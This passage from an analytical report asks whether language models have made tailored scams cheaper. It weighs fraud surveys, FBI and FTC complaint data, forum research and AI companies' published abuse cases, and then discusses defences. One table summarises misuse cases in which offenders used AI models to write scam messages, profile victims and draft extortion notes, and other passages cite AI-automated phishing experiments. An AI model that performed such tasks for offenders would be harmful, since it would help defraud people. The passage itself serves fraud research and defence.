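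By the same reasoning, the number of encounters can't easily explain the gap in stress. If every encounter carried equal risk, victims would average 4.0 stressful events only if stress and encounters had a correlation of about 0.9, even if the number of stressful events varied a great deal. With a more ordinary correlation of 0.3, victims would average about 2.7 events. The rest of the gap needs another cause, which could be lower resistance or that people in trouble encounter more dangerous kinds of scam, such as those about legal help.

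The fraud could also have caused some of the stress. Losing savings can lead to debt, family quarrels and illness, which victims may include when they list stressful events afterwards. Bai, Ho and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies in *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization* and found that fraud victims had more anxiety, depression and distress. But most of the quantitative studies they reviewed questioned people only once, so some of the distress may have come before the fraud. Similarly, victims in the AARP survey were more likely than non-victims to have frozen their credit and to use a different password for every account, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they had started doing so before or after losing money.

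Memory probably widens the gap too. Someone who lost money has a reason to look for an explanation and may remember that it happened in the month after a funeral, while someone who deleted a scam email has probably forgotten the week it arrived. Victims may even forget the fraud itself. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, surveyed 934 people at addresses from which postal inspectors had intercepted payments to mail scammers, and 34.6% reported no fraud in the past year. Forgetting may not explain all of these answers, because some of the payments were more than a year old and, since the inspectors supplied no names, another member of the household may have answered.

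Across the whole sample, lonely people and people without emergency savings reported more incidents. This fits AARP's explanation, although how often people saw friends and family made no difference. Stress probably makes people easier to defraud, but by less than the twofold difference in the raw figures.

### Complaints in the first months of COVID-19

Counting events as they happen avoids relying on memory. *Vulnerability and fraud* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared the daily number of complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, with the daily number of confirmed COVID-19 cases from January to July 2020. When the daily growth rate of cases was 10 percentage points higher, the growth rate of complaints was about 1.3 points higher. The paper describes this as a 64% jump in fraud, but the 64% is the increase in the growth rate of complaints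 (1.285% divided by the average daily growth of 2%), not an increase in the amount of fraud.

More complaints could mean that people had become more willing to report, so the researchers checked for this using Google searches. They divided the days in half by how often people searched for terms such as "pandemic", a measure of stress, and again by how often they searched for terms such as "scam", a measure of awareness. The link between cases and complaints was about nine times as strong on high-stress days as on low-stress days. It was also clear on days of low fraud awareness but absent on days of high awareness. They concluded that people had become more vulnerable, and that greater awareness did not explain the rise in complaints.

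This is a clever check, but the search terms are rough proxies. Searches for "pandemic" rise and fall with news coverage, and the high-stress days probably fall in the weeks when cases, lockdowns and relief payments arrived together. People who search for "scam" may be those who avoid losing money, and people can report a fraud without searching for the word.

The source of the complaints is a bigger limitation. They came from the FTC's page of COVID-19 and stimulus reports, so the count was almost certain to be tiny before the epidemic. It would have risen even if scammers had sent the same number of messages and only changed the story. The figures show how quickly offenders adopted the new pretext, but not how much total fraud increased.

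Complaint data, unlike surveys, also miss the people who never reported a scam. Maine, the worst-affected state, had 83 complaints per 100,000 people over about seven months, which is less than 0.1% of its population. AARP's figures imply that 13% of adults lost money to some scam within a year. The scams and periods differ, but the complaints can include only a small share of victims, and nobody knows whether that share stays the same from month to month.

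### What surveys of particular crises found

For *Financial Scams Targeting Older Adults During COVID-19*, Beach, Czaja and colleagues (2022) surveyed older people in Pittsburgh and New York by phone. For *Financial Exploitation of Older Adults*, Teaster, Roberto and colleagues (2021) invited people aged 60 and over on university research registries to take an online survey. The best figures for the United Kingdom come from the ONS, which added questions on phishing to its crime survey in October 2021.

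Some surveys deal specifically with disasters. The US Census Bureau asked people displaced by a disaster whether, in the following month, they had received offers that seemed like a scam. Rumbach and McTarnaghan (2023) analyzed the 2023 results in *More than 3 million Americans were displaced by a disaster*. *Disaster Assistance Scams*, a May 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, used a later round. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' association, reported a 2025 poll in *More than One-Third of Americans Have Experienced Fraudulent Activities* (2025).

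| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach and colleagues | 380 older Americans, June–September 2020 | COVID scams involving products, financial help or charities | 18.4% encountered one; 13% of those were scammed |
| Teaster and colleagues | 997 Americans aged 60 or over, early in the pandemic | Scam attempts about COVID issues | 57% had one |
| ONS | Adults in England and Wales, October 2021–March 2022 | Possible phishing messages in the past month | 50% had one; 3% of those replied or clicked |
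| Rumbach and McTarnaghan | Displaced adults among 826,941 Americans, December 2022–October 2023 | Scam-like offers in the month after a disaster | About half had "some" or "a lot" |
| GAO | Displaced adults among 70,429 Americans, June–July 2024 | The same | 61.5–77.3% had a possible scam offer |
| AICPA | 2,093 American adults, June 2025 | Fraud after a natural disaster, at any time | 37% had experienced it |

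The two studies of older Americans cover nearly the same months, but their results differ by a factor of three. Beach and colleagues surveyed a mixed group by phone. In the other study, 93% of the registry members were white, and all of them used the internet, where about half of the contacts took place. Neither sample represents the country. The 13% who were scammed in the phone survey were about nine people, too few for a reliable estimate.

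The Census figures have no comparison group. About half of displaced Americans said they had received some or a lot of scam-like offers in the month after their disaster, but half of all adults in England and Wales said they had received a possible phishing message in the month before they were surveyed, without any disaster. The countries and questions differ, so this doesn't show that disasters make no difference, but the American figure alone can't show that scam offers rise after a disaster. The higher figure for 2024 probably includes people who had received only "a little". It comes from perhaps a thousand displaced people, and only 6.5% of the households that the Census Bureau invited took part.

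The accountants' 37% figure is even harder to interpret. Respondents could count a disaster from any year, and the fraud could include price gouging, which doesn't involve deception. About 53% of adults had been through a disaster. The 37% could be a share of all adults, which would mean that 70% of those affected by a disaster had experienced fraud. It could also be a share of only those affected, which would make the number of victims about half as large. GAO cautions against relying on the poll's figures for smaller groups.

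Here too, far fewer people file complaints than report possible scams in surveys. In 2023 and 2024, the Justice Department's disaster fraud center referred fewer than 2,600 complaints that GAO identified as possibly involving scams on survivors or donors. The Census survey implies that roughly two million or more displaced people received a suspicious offer in a single year. Most of them presumably lost nothing, but the gap is too wide for complaints to show where or when such scams are common.

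There is less survey evidence on scams that exploited the rise in the cost of living. Scammers did use it, sending messages that imitated energy companies or offered cash support. But the latest ONS release, covering the year to March 2025, lists buying and selling online, investments and deliveries as the common reasons for contact, and it has no figure for offers of help with bills. People in the poorest households were less likely to be fraud victims than people in the richest, after the ONS allowed for age, disability and other factors. Hardship may make people easier to persuade, but poorer people also have less to steal and make fewer purchases that can go wrong.

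### The rise that came before chatbots

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so data from earlier in the pandemic show how a crisis affected fraud before generative AI made scams cheap to tailor. The ONS interviewed 31,204 people by phone for the year to March 2022 and estimated that there were 4.5 million frauds in England and Wales. That was 25% more than in the year before the pandemic, after adjusting for the switch from face-to-face interviews. Most of the increase came from fraud with some online element. In the United States, reports of fraud to the FTC rose 45% between 2019 and 2020, but these are complaints and have the weaknesses already described.

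Offenders did this with bulk tools. AARP mentions cheap automated calls, mass emails and forged caller numbers. In England and Wales, 54% of people who had received phishing messages had received one from a sender posing as a delivery company. The senders didn't need to know who was waiting for a parcel, because so many people were shopping online.

Crisis-exploiting scams don't account for all of the 25% rise. The ONS suggests that changes in people's habits, such as more online shopping, gave ordinary fraudsters more opportunities. The survey had measured fraud only since 2017, and its estimates had gone up and down since. Even so, fraud rose during a crisis without language models, so a rise after a later flood or recession can't by itself be attributed to AI.

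Much disaster fraud still involves little technology. GAO describes a man who signed more than 38 contracts in Sarasota County, Florida, after Hurricane Ian, collected deposits of $1,500 to $15,000 and never started work. The report's clearest example of AI is fake copies of a state's emergency website, some with an AI-generated image of the US vice president. State officials knew of nobody who had donated through them. GAO's blog post on the same findings, *After A Disaster, Survivors May Get Hit Again By Scammers* (2026), lists AI among the technologies that have made scams more frequent and harder to detect, but gives no figures for the share of scams that involve AI.

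If language models have changed these scams, the change should be easiest to see in private crises, where finding people and writing to them used to take human time. Repeating AARP's 2021 survey with the same questions would show whether the gap between 4.0 and 1.9 has widened. AARP's newer survey can't show this because it asked a different question, about people's whole lifetimes. In that survey, 38% of 1,696 adults said they had ever had money stolen through fraud or their information misused (AARP, 2026).

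### What the surveys leave out

Dana would count as a victim in most of these surveys. For *In their own words* (2023), Junger, Koning and colleagues asked 2,864 people in the Netherlands about eleven types of fraud in 2020, including whether they had "paid to get a job that did not exist". She could answer yes, but her answer would not show that the recruiter knew about the warehouse or had written two days after her post.

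The Dutch researchers came closer than most, because they let people explain in their own words how they had seen through an attempt. Of the 958 who did, 69% had recognized the fraud and 7.1% mentioned personal knowledge. That last category may include messages that didn't fit the recipient's life, but the researchers were studying how people detect fraud and did not ask whether the messages fit.

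The ONS asks about contact with the offender and the reason for it, and finds that victims had no contact in 79% of frauds. Many of those are card frauds, which a tailored conversation could not have caused. The release does not report what the offender already knew in the other 21%. The Census question covers whether an offer seemed like a scam, but not whether it mentioned the person's house or insurer.

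A few extra questions could test the link. Interviewers would put them to everyone, including people who had lost nothing and people who had no crisis:

1. In the past 12 months, did any of these happen to you: losing a job, a serious illness, the death of someone close, a separation, a lost pet, or damage to your home from a flood, fire or storm? In which month?
2. Did you, or anyone else, mention it online where strangers could see it? In which month?
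3. In the past three months, did anyone you didn't know offer you a job, help with debts or bills, a medical treatment, help claiming money, or news of something you had lost?
4. Did the first message mention your employer, the name of someone you know, or the event itself?
5. Could a stranger have found those facts online at the time?
6. Did the message arrive before or after the event, and before or after the post? By how many days?
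7. Did you reply, and did you send money or personal information? If you stopped, why?

The order matters. Asking about life events first, before any mention of fraud, gives victims less reason to search their memories for an explanation. Asking everyone about fake job offers shows how often such offers fit by chance. If 5% of all adults received one in three months, and so did 6% of people who lost a job and kept quiet about it, but 20% of those who had posted about it, the difference between 6% and 20% would be good evidence that offenders use the posts. (These figures are invented.)

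The important comparison is between people who posted about a crisis and people who had one without posting, since both groups were under stress. A survey the size of AARP's would be large enough to make it. With 800 people who had posted and 1,600 who had not, and 15% of those who had not posted losing money, researchers could expect to detect a rate of about 20% among those who had. People who post may also spend more time online and so encounter more scams of every kind. To allow for that, interviewers could ask how often they post about other things, and researchers could compare those who posted about a crisis with people who post as often about hobbies.

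Recipients usually can't tell whether an AI system wrote a message, so the survey questions don't cover this. Repeating the questions every year would help show whether AI plays a role. If scammers' advantage from targeting people who had posted publicly grew as models became cheaper, and scams based on public disasters showed no such growth, the most likely explanation would be that researching targets had become cheaper.

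To establish whether the stress came first, researchers must question the same people more than once, recording life events in one round and frauds in the next. Two existing surveys could do this. The Dutch researchers drew their sample from a standing panel of about 5,000 households, and the Household Pulse Survey began following the same respondents over time in October 2024 (Census Bureau, *About the Household Pulse Survey*). Researchers could also ask respondents for permission to check the dates of their posts. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) made a similar check in *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents*, matching survey answers with postal inspectors' records of payments to scammers.

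## Checking the estimate against fraud statistics and offenders' behaviour

If researching and writing to one person now costs a few cents, fraud data should show four changes. Offenders should make more attempts, and a larger share should contain personal details. More ordinary people should lose money, because it has become worth contacting people who are unlikely to respond. The average loss should fall, because offenders can cover their costs while taking less from each victim. These changes should have begun some time after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, since offenders had to adopt the tools first.

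The newest figures show fraud rising, but they match these predictions poorly. Several sources also changed their questions or reporting systems in the years that matter most.

### More attempts

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organization, surveyed 4,682 adults in spring 2026 and found that 91% had encountered a cyberattack or digital scam attempt (*2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report*). The figure in its *2024 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* was 46%. CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* presents the new results as evidence that AI is making digital fraud skyrocket.

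The researchers changed the question, though. In 2024, they asked people whether they had ever encountered a cyberattack or digital scam. In 2026, they listed eleven kinds and asked people which they had encountered. The most common answer, at 78%, was an unexpected spam message from a stranger, which many people would not have thought of as an attack. The Pew Research Center used a different list in 2025 and got 73%.

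Asking whether something has *ever* happened is also a poor way to detect a recent increase. Aspen Digital's *2025 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2025), from the same series, includes a question about the past 12 months. In both April 2024 and April 2025, about 15% of Americans said they had experienced none of the listed problems. If almost everyone already gets scam messages, the share who get them can hardly rise, even if the number of messages doubles.

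Complaints about phishing and spoofing to IC3, the FBI's complaint center, fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025. That doesn't show that offenders sent fewer messages, because people may have stopped reporting them. Complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 to 48,064 while the total fell, which looks more like a change in how people filed complaints, or how IC3 sorted them, than a change in crime.

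### A larger tailored share

Only one recent survey seems to measure directly how often scams are personalized. *Scams are part of everyday American life* (Higginbotham, 2026) reports that one in five people in the Consumer Reports survey said their most recent scam or attack attempt had been customized using their personal details. That is far above Barracuda's 2022 figure for spear phishing, which made up about 0.4% of the malicious and junk email it detected.

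Barracuda counted emails in company mailboxes, while the survey counted the emails, phone calls and texts that people remembered. A message with personal details is easier to remember than one without. "Personal details" could also mean just a name and a bank, which an offender can insert from a stolen customer list without AI. Consumer Reports itself lists abundant leaked personal data among the causes of scam losses, and such data may be getting easier to find. In England and Wales, the ONS estimates that incidents of unauthorized access to personal information rose 29%, to 689,000, in the year to June 2026.

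One in five is still a high share, but it would be much more useful with a matching figure from 2021. Repeating the question in 2027 would at least show whether the share is rising or falling.

### More victims

The Crime Survey for England and Wales is the best series for this purpose because its interviewers ask the same questions every year and, unlike complaint data, it doesn't depend on people reporting the fraud. In the latest release, which covers interviews from July 2025 to June 2026, the ONS estimates that there were 4.5 million frauds, 11% more than in the year before.

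The trend depends heavily on the starting point:

| Survey year | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|
| To March 2017 | 3.4 million |
| To March 2022 (phone interviews) | 4.5 million |
| To March 2024 | 3.2 million |
| To March 2025 | 4.2 million |
| To June 2026 | 4.5 million |

The latest fraud estimate matches the one for the year to March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, although the comparison isn't exact because the ONS interviewed people by phone during the pandemic. Fraud has risen by about 40% since March 2024, as people worried about AI would expect, but the 2024 estimate was lower than the one for 2017.

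The ONS attributes the latest increase to bank and credit account fraud, usually the use of a victim's card or account details, which rose 13% to 2.8 million incidents. All other frauds, including fake sellers, fake jobs, romance scams and investment scams, went from about 1.6 million to about 1.7 million, a change that could be due to rounding. Dana would be in this second group. Some victims of tailored emails would be in the first group, because those emails can also steal card details, but the survey shows no sign of a surge in frauds where a stranger talks someone into paying.

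US survey results are similarly flat. In 2024, 9% of adults told Consumer Reports that they had lost money to a digital scam or cyberattack at some point. Aspen Digital reported one in ten for 2025 and described the rate as unchanged. The 2026 figure is 17%, but only 10% lost money for good. The other 7% got their money back, and Consumer Reports counts them as victims because they would have lost it with a less protective payment method. The earlier surveys may also have included some people who recovered their money, in which case there was a small rise. Surveys of two to five thousand people could easily miss a rise of two percentage points, which would mean about five million more victims.

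Estimates of fraud depend so much on how survey questions are worded that even government surveys can differ by a factor of ten. For 2017, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics put the share of people who had been victims of financial fraud within a year at 1.25%, while a survey for the FTC put it at 15.9%. Only a survey that asks the same questions each time can show a trend.

### Smaller sums

Complaint data point the other way. The FTC told a congressional committee in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that Americans reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses in 2025, up from just over $12 billion in 2024. Losses grew faster than the number of reports, which rose from 2.6 million to 3 million, so the average loss per report increased. The FTC attributes the long-term rise largely to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

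The FBI figures show more detail. The averages here are total losses divided by complaints:

| Crime type | Complaints, 2023 | Complaints, 2025 | Average loss, 2023 | Average loss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 39,570 | 72,984 | $115,500 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 21,489 | 24,768 | $137,100 | $123,000 |
| Government impersonation | 14,190 | 32,424 | $27,800 | $24,600 |
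| Romance | 17,823 | 23,159 | $36,600 | $40,100 |
| Employment | 15,443 | 24,688 | $4,500 | $14,700 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 298,878 | 191,561 | $63 | $1,127 |

Government impersonation comes closest to the predicted pattern, with more than twice as many complaints and slightly smaller losses. Business email compromise changed in the same direction, but by much less. Employment fraud, the category that fits Dana's case, grew by 60% in two years. That growth is consistent with cheap fake recruiters, but the average loss more than tripled.

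These averages are weak evidence against the prediction, because people who lose small amounts rarely file complaints. The median loss in the Consumer Reports survey was $235, compared with an average of $20,699 in the FBI's data. If automated scams took $50 each from millions of people, few of those losses would appear in complaint data. Only repeated surveys could detect them, and Consumer Reports has not published a comparable earlier median.

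### Other reasons for the totals to rise

Reported fraud losses in the US were growing quickly before offenders had chatbots. The FTC says they rose nearly 430% from 2020 to 2025, which puts the 2020 figure at about $3 billion. They roughly tripled to nearly $9 billion by 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect, then rose by about three quarters over the next three years. The annual increases have grown again, from over $1 billion in 2023 to more than $3 billion in 2025. AI may have contributed to that, but several other causes would produce the same pattern.

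**Scam compounds.** The FBI attributes $7.2 billion of the 2025 losses, more than a third of all losses reported to it, to cryptocurrency investment fraud. Groups working from compounds in Southeast Asia run most of this fraud, and they can grow simply by adding workers. Investment fraud as a whole accounts for about half of the increase in losses between 2024 and 2025.

**Payments that are hard to reverse.** In the Consumer Reports survey, 61% of people who had paid by credit card got their money back after their most recent scam, compared with 37% for bank transfers, 15% for payment apps and 5% for cryptocurrency. The FTC's reports show the largest total losses through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency. As more money moves through instant or irreversible payments, a scam with the same message and the same number of victims takes more money, so *m* rises in the cost formulas while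 *c* stays the same.

**Better reporting.** A study cited by the FTC found that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles consumer complaints. If that share rose to 5.5%, it would account for the whole 15% increase in reports to the FTC in 2025 with no increase in fraud. Reporting did improve in Britain, where the police launched a new national system, Report Fraud, in December 2025. In the year to June 2026, reports made directly to the system rose 15%, and reports from the banking industry body UK Finance rose 79%. The ONS attributes the rise in UK Finance reports mainly to closer engagement with the body's members, and some of the rise in direct reports to improvements in the system.

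The FBI and FTC totals aren't independent evidence either. The FTC's database includes complaints that people made to the FBI, along with reports from nearly 180 other sources, so a rise in FBI complaints partly causes the rise in the FTC's figures. Total complaints to the FBI rose from 859,532 in 2024 to 1,008,597 in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

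Impersonation scams should benefit more than most scams from a well-chosen pretext, but losses to them have grown more slowly than fraud losses overall. According to the FTC, losses to impersonation scams have nearly tripled since 2020, while total fraud losses have grown more than fivefold.

### The FBI's $893 million

For 2025, the FBI separately reported 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893,346,472. That is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in reported losses.

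A complaint counts as "AI related" if the information in it contains a reference to artificial intelligence. The label therefore depends mostly on what the victim noticed or suspected. The error can go in either direction:

- Victims like Dana, who can't tell that a model wrote to them, won't mention AI, so their losses are left out.
- Someone who paid for a nonexistent AI trading program would mention AI, and the loss would count even if a person wrote every message. The FTC has brought several cases against companies for false claims about AI products, including some that promised easy earnings. Victims may also blame AI for an ordinary scam because the news has taught them to expect it.

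A small calculation shows how little the 4.3% settles. Let *a* be the true share of losses in which the offender used AI, *r* the share of those losses where the complaint mentions it, and *f* the share of the other losses where the complaint mentions AI anyway. Then

$$4.3\% = r\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

Nobody has measured *r* or *f*, so these values are invented:

| Victims mention AI when it was used (*r*) | Victims mention AI when it wasn't (*f*) | True AI share of losses (*a*) |
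|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 43% |
| 10% | 2% | 28% |
| 50% | 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 4% | 0.6% |

The FBI reports that losses in investment complaints mentioning AI came to $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion. It says this demonstrates that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved, but the gap would look the same if most of those scams used no AI. The accounts of scam-compound insiders who described daily use of ChatGPT are better support for the FBI's view.

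The breakdown by crime type is more informative than the total:

| Crime type | Complaints that mention AI | Share of that type's complaints | Share of that type's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI says these scammers use AI to generate thousands of slightly different conversations and to fake videos of celebrities or executives recommending an investment. A fake celebrity video is a bulk method, since everyone sees the same one. Mentions of AI are rarest in business email compromise and phishing, the two categories where a tailored email matters most. These reports may understate the use of AI, because an email gives its reader few clues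 that a model wrote it, whereas a faked video or cloned voice may have visible or audible flaws.

Even the employment figure partly covers a different kind of fraud. The FBI's example is fake applicants who alter their voices in online interviews to get access to a company's network, which is the reverse of Dana's scam.

IC3's comparison of complaints from people over 60 lists AI as not tracked in 2023 and 2024, so it can't show a trend yet. A rise in 2026 would be ambiguous, because growing public awareness of AI would raise both *r* and *f*.

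### What offenders discuss on forums

Offenders' own conversations can show what they do, which complaints and surveys can't. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas, who work with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from criminal forums and channels, covering over 15 years.

They describe two ways that AI might change cybercrime. In the more disruptive one, the "stand-alone complex", someone packages the work of a whole gang into software that one person can run. In the milder one, "vibercrime", chatbots make it easier for beginners to write code, but the business stays the same. A personalized-scam system that finds targets, writes to them, talks to them and collects the money would be an example of the stand-alone complex.

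Hughes and his co-authors found that generative AI had not noticeably lowered the skill needed to start offending. Beginners got little out of coding assistants because they could already use ready-made scripts. Skilled people mostly used chatbots where they would once have searched for code to copy. Offenders generally used mainstream products rather than models built for crime, and the researchers saw encouraging signs that the products' safeguards were limiting harm.

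Fraud was among the exceptions. The researchers found the most disruptive uses in logistics and automation, especially running large numbers of fake accounts and producing "approach emails and social frauds". They also mention some romance scams, and schemes that each bring in a little money for almost no work. This supports the claim that AI has cut the cost of contacting people. It doesn't show that the messages are tailored, and scammers who make little profit per target have little reason to research anyone, as Herley argued about bulk fraud.

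The researchers also argue that criminal businesses struggle to grow until they automate the dull work of administration, customer management and cashing out. In the cost formulas, this work falls under the follow-up costs, *h*.

The study has a large gap in its coverage of fraud because it deliberately excludes serious organized crime, including the compounds behind the biggest losses. Operations that recruit and train their own workers have little need to ask strangers on a forum for advice. Someone with a profitable new method also has good reason to keep quiet about it.

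### What AI companies have caught

AI companies can see what users ask their models to do, and they publish some of the cases in which they banned criminals and spies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have described the following:

| Company and date | User | What the model did | Source of the facts about victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Romance scammers using a Telegram bot with over 10,000 monthly users | Wrote messages | The conversation |
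| Anthropic, August 2025 | A Russian-speaking criminal | Built profiles of victims | Data stolen from their computers |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | An extortionist who attacked at least 17 organizations | Chose ransom demands and wrote the notes | Stolen files |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | A fake-job operation, probably in Cambodia | Wrote and translated short job offers | None needed |
| Google, January 2025 | Iranian state hackers | Researched defence experts and drafted phishing | Public sources |
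| Google, February 2026 | North Korean state hackers posing as recruiters | Profiled valuable targets | Public sources |

In two of these six cases, the model researched people from public sources. Both involved governments choosing a few valuable targets, the kind of people Herley expected attackers to spend effort on even without AI. No offender in the six cases used a model to turn private individuals' public posts into a fraud. The criminal in the second row did profile ordinary people, but from stolen browsing data, which is more private than anything they had posted and didn't have to be searched for.

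In OpenAI's case, which is the most like Dana's, the operation sent out job offers in several languages, promising high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts, and then asked people for money. The method did not require knowing that a particular person had lost a job. Translation let the operation reach more countries with the same story.

Six cases are a small selection, and companies choose which ones to publish. They favor cases that are striking, finished and safe to describe, so the count doesn't measure the share of scams that use profiling. But it should be easier for companies to notice a program that feeds a model thousands of strangers' posts and asks for an email to each person than a worker who asks for a translation, because a translated love letter looks innocent. If profiling were common on the big commercial services, it would probably be overrepresented in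 these reports.

However, a company sees only its own service, and no provider sees an offender who runs a downloaded model, the kind of model Czybik and colleagues used.

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* of October 2025 includes a 54% click rate for AI-automated phishing and a claim of up to 50 times the profit, but both come from Heiding and colleagues' study of volunteers rather than from real attacks.

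### How much malicious email a model wrote

Estimates of the share of phishing emails that involve AI range from under 1% to over 80%. Hoxhunt, a security-training company, examined 386,000 phishing emails in 2024 and judged that AI had written between 0.7% and 4.7% of them. KnowBe4, a competitor, found some sign of AI in 82.6% of phishing emails from September 2024 to February 2025. Part of the gap arises because Hoxhunt counted only emails written by AI, while KnowBe4 counted those with any sign of its use. Both companies sell training against the threat they are measuring.

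Barracuda and researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago trained a detector using emails sent before ChatGPT's release, which they could safely assume people had written. They then tracked the share of emails it flagged as AI-written over time. By April 2025, it flagged 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise messages.

If offenders were mainly using models to tailor messages, AI use should be more common in business email compromise than in spam, because business email compromise depends on knowing who works for whom, while spam depends on volume. The researchers also thought that offenders were using AI to polish their English and try out different wordings. So offenders seem to have adopted the models first for spam, which was already cheap to send.

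Emails in business email compromise are often only a sentence or two long, such as a question about whether the recipient is at their desk. Detectors do badly on short texts, so the true share could be well above 14%. Detectors also can't tell when a person has used a model to research a target and then written the email by hand.

### Two readings of the evidence

One reading is that offenders have adopted personalized scams and the statistics can't show it. Victims rarely know how the offender found them or who wrote the message, and fewer than one in twenty complain. AI companies can't see offenders who run their own models, and those who work in compounds don't post on forums. One in five Americans reports a recent attempt that used personal details, and complaints about employment and government-impersonation fraud have risen much faster than a general increase in reporting would explain.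 The tools have been cheap enough for such scams since about 2024, when the British fraud estimates also started climbing again.

The other interpretation is that offenders could tailor messages cheaply but mostly choose not to. On the Braunschweig numbers, tailoring earned only about 12 cents more per target than generic email, and an offender with millions of addresses can send more messages instead. With a fake celebrity video or a job offer in ten languages, susceptible people respond on their own, so offenders don't need to pick them out. Offenders who want personal facts can buy stolen data or get them from the victim during the conversation.

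The second reading fits the evidence better, at least up to early 2026. It explains why the largest losses come from long conversations, why AI is more common in spam than in business email compromise, and why spies did most of the documented profiling from public sources. The first reading can explain these patterns only by assuming that the missing cases are hidden, and that assumption could explain almost any pattern. Under both readings, offenders use AI widely for translation, drafting and chat.

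The evidence for the second reading is also older than the current tools. The email study ends in April 2025, and most of the company reports date from 2025. The latest British survey covers frauds up to May 2026, but people interviewed early in the survey year described frauds from as far back as July 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, including at the research step, which was a weakness of the Braunschweig emails. If that changes what offenders do, the change would probably show in the British count of frauds outside bank and credit accounts, which is 1.7 million and has barely moved so far.

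## Which defences raise the cost again

The defences act on different parts of the cost formula. Publishing less, or making posts harder to collect, raises the cost of contacting a target (*c*). Filters and training lower the click rate (*p*). Checks on payments lower the conversion rate (*q*), and closing money mules' accounts raises the cost of follow-up (*h*).

The automated emails in Braunschweig cost four cents each to produce and send, and 10% of recipients clicked. At a borrowed conversion rate of 2.35%, each victim costs the offender $17, or $102 if every click needs $2 of follow-up. Each victim brings in $136, which is also a borrowed figure.

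### Publishing less

The Braunschweig employees with the longest profiles clicked least on tailored emails, so trimming a long public profile to a medium one probably achieves little. Removing everything may still help, because the software could not tailor an email to anyone it didn't find.

An offender who finds nothing about a person online can still send them a generic email. In the fair comparison from Braunschweig, about 5% of people clicked on generic emails, so disappearing from the web might halve a person's risk from any one email. It would not make the fraud more expensive, because generic emails cost the offender less per victim than tailored ones.

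Few people can take everything about themselves offline. Czybik and colleagues note that universities and public bodies have to publish names, roles and email addresses, and they recommend cutting only unnecessary details. Heiding and colleagues suggest deleting information that is useful to an attacker but not to its owner. Dana's post about the closed warehouse was useful to both her and an attacker. The Instagram drafts each contained only one or two true facts, so a partial clean-up may leave enough for a scam.

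Platforms can raise *c* for everyone at once by limiting bulk collection. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* collected thousands of Instagram posts without having to bypass any security. Czybik and colleagues left out LinkedIn and Facebook because collecting from them would have cost more and carried a greater risk of detection.

A small extra cost per profile would be enough to stop scammers from tailoring low-value scams. At $136 per victim and with free follow-up, tailoring earned 12 cents more per target than generic email, so adding 12 cents to the cost of each profile would remove the reason to tailor. At $1,120 per victim, the FBI's average for phishing complaints in 2025, the added cost would have to be about $1.20. It is unclear how much the platforms' current limits add, and those limits do nothing about stolen customer data.

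### Filters

Czybik and colleagues report that the university's commercial spam filter and threat management system flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. The sending server was exempt from the filter during the live mailing, so the figure must come from elsewhere, presumably a separate test without the exemption.

The researchers describe that test only briefly, so it is hard to tell whether the filter could consider the sender's reputation and the number of similar emails arriving at once, as it would with real mail. The result is good evidence that the wording almost never gave the emails away, but weaker evidence about a real campaign, in which patterns build up. The researchers note that their sender names would have been a reliable signal, since the software chose from only twelve invented senders. The 2024 volunteer experiment gives some support to the pessimistic view, because its emails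 had no exemption and filters still blocked none of the AI-written ones.

A language model may detect suspicious emails better than a conventional filter. Heiding and colleagues asked models to rate how suspicious each of 381 emails was, from 0 to 100, and counted a score of 50 or more as a detection.

| Type of email | Number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged | GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, for the 2024 volunteers | 51 | 100% | 15% |
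| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Phishing by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Genuine | 18 | 0% | 11% |

Claude caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and flagged no genuine emails. GPT-4o caught only about 26%, so the result depends heavily on the model. Claude's rate would probably be lower in a real inbox, because all ten of its misses were ordinary phishing emails, which made up only 15% of the phishing in the test but probably make up most of it in practice.

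When the researchers asked Claude for its reasons, it often cited the sender's address or other details about the sender. An email from a colleague's hijacked account would not contain that clue. The researchers have not yet tested detection on emails written specifically to evade it.

Eighteen genuine emails are far too few to show that false alarms are rare. If Claude wrongly flagged 15% of genuine mail, the chance of seeing no false alarms among 18 would be

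$$0.85^{18} \approx 5\%$$

which is unlikely but possible. In 1,000 emails of which ten are phishing, a 15% rate would mean about 150 false alarms for ten real detections, and people would soon ignore the warnings. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the researchers would need about 3,000 genuine emails without a single false alarm.

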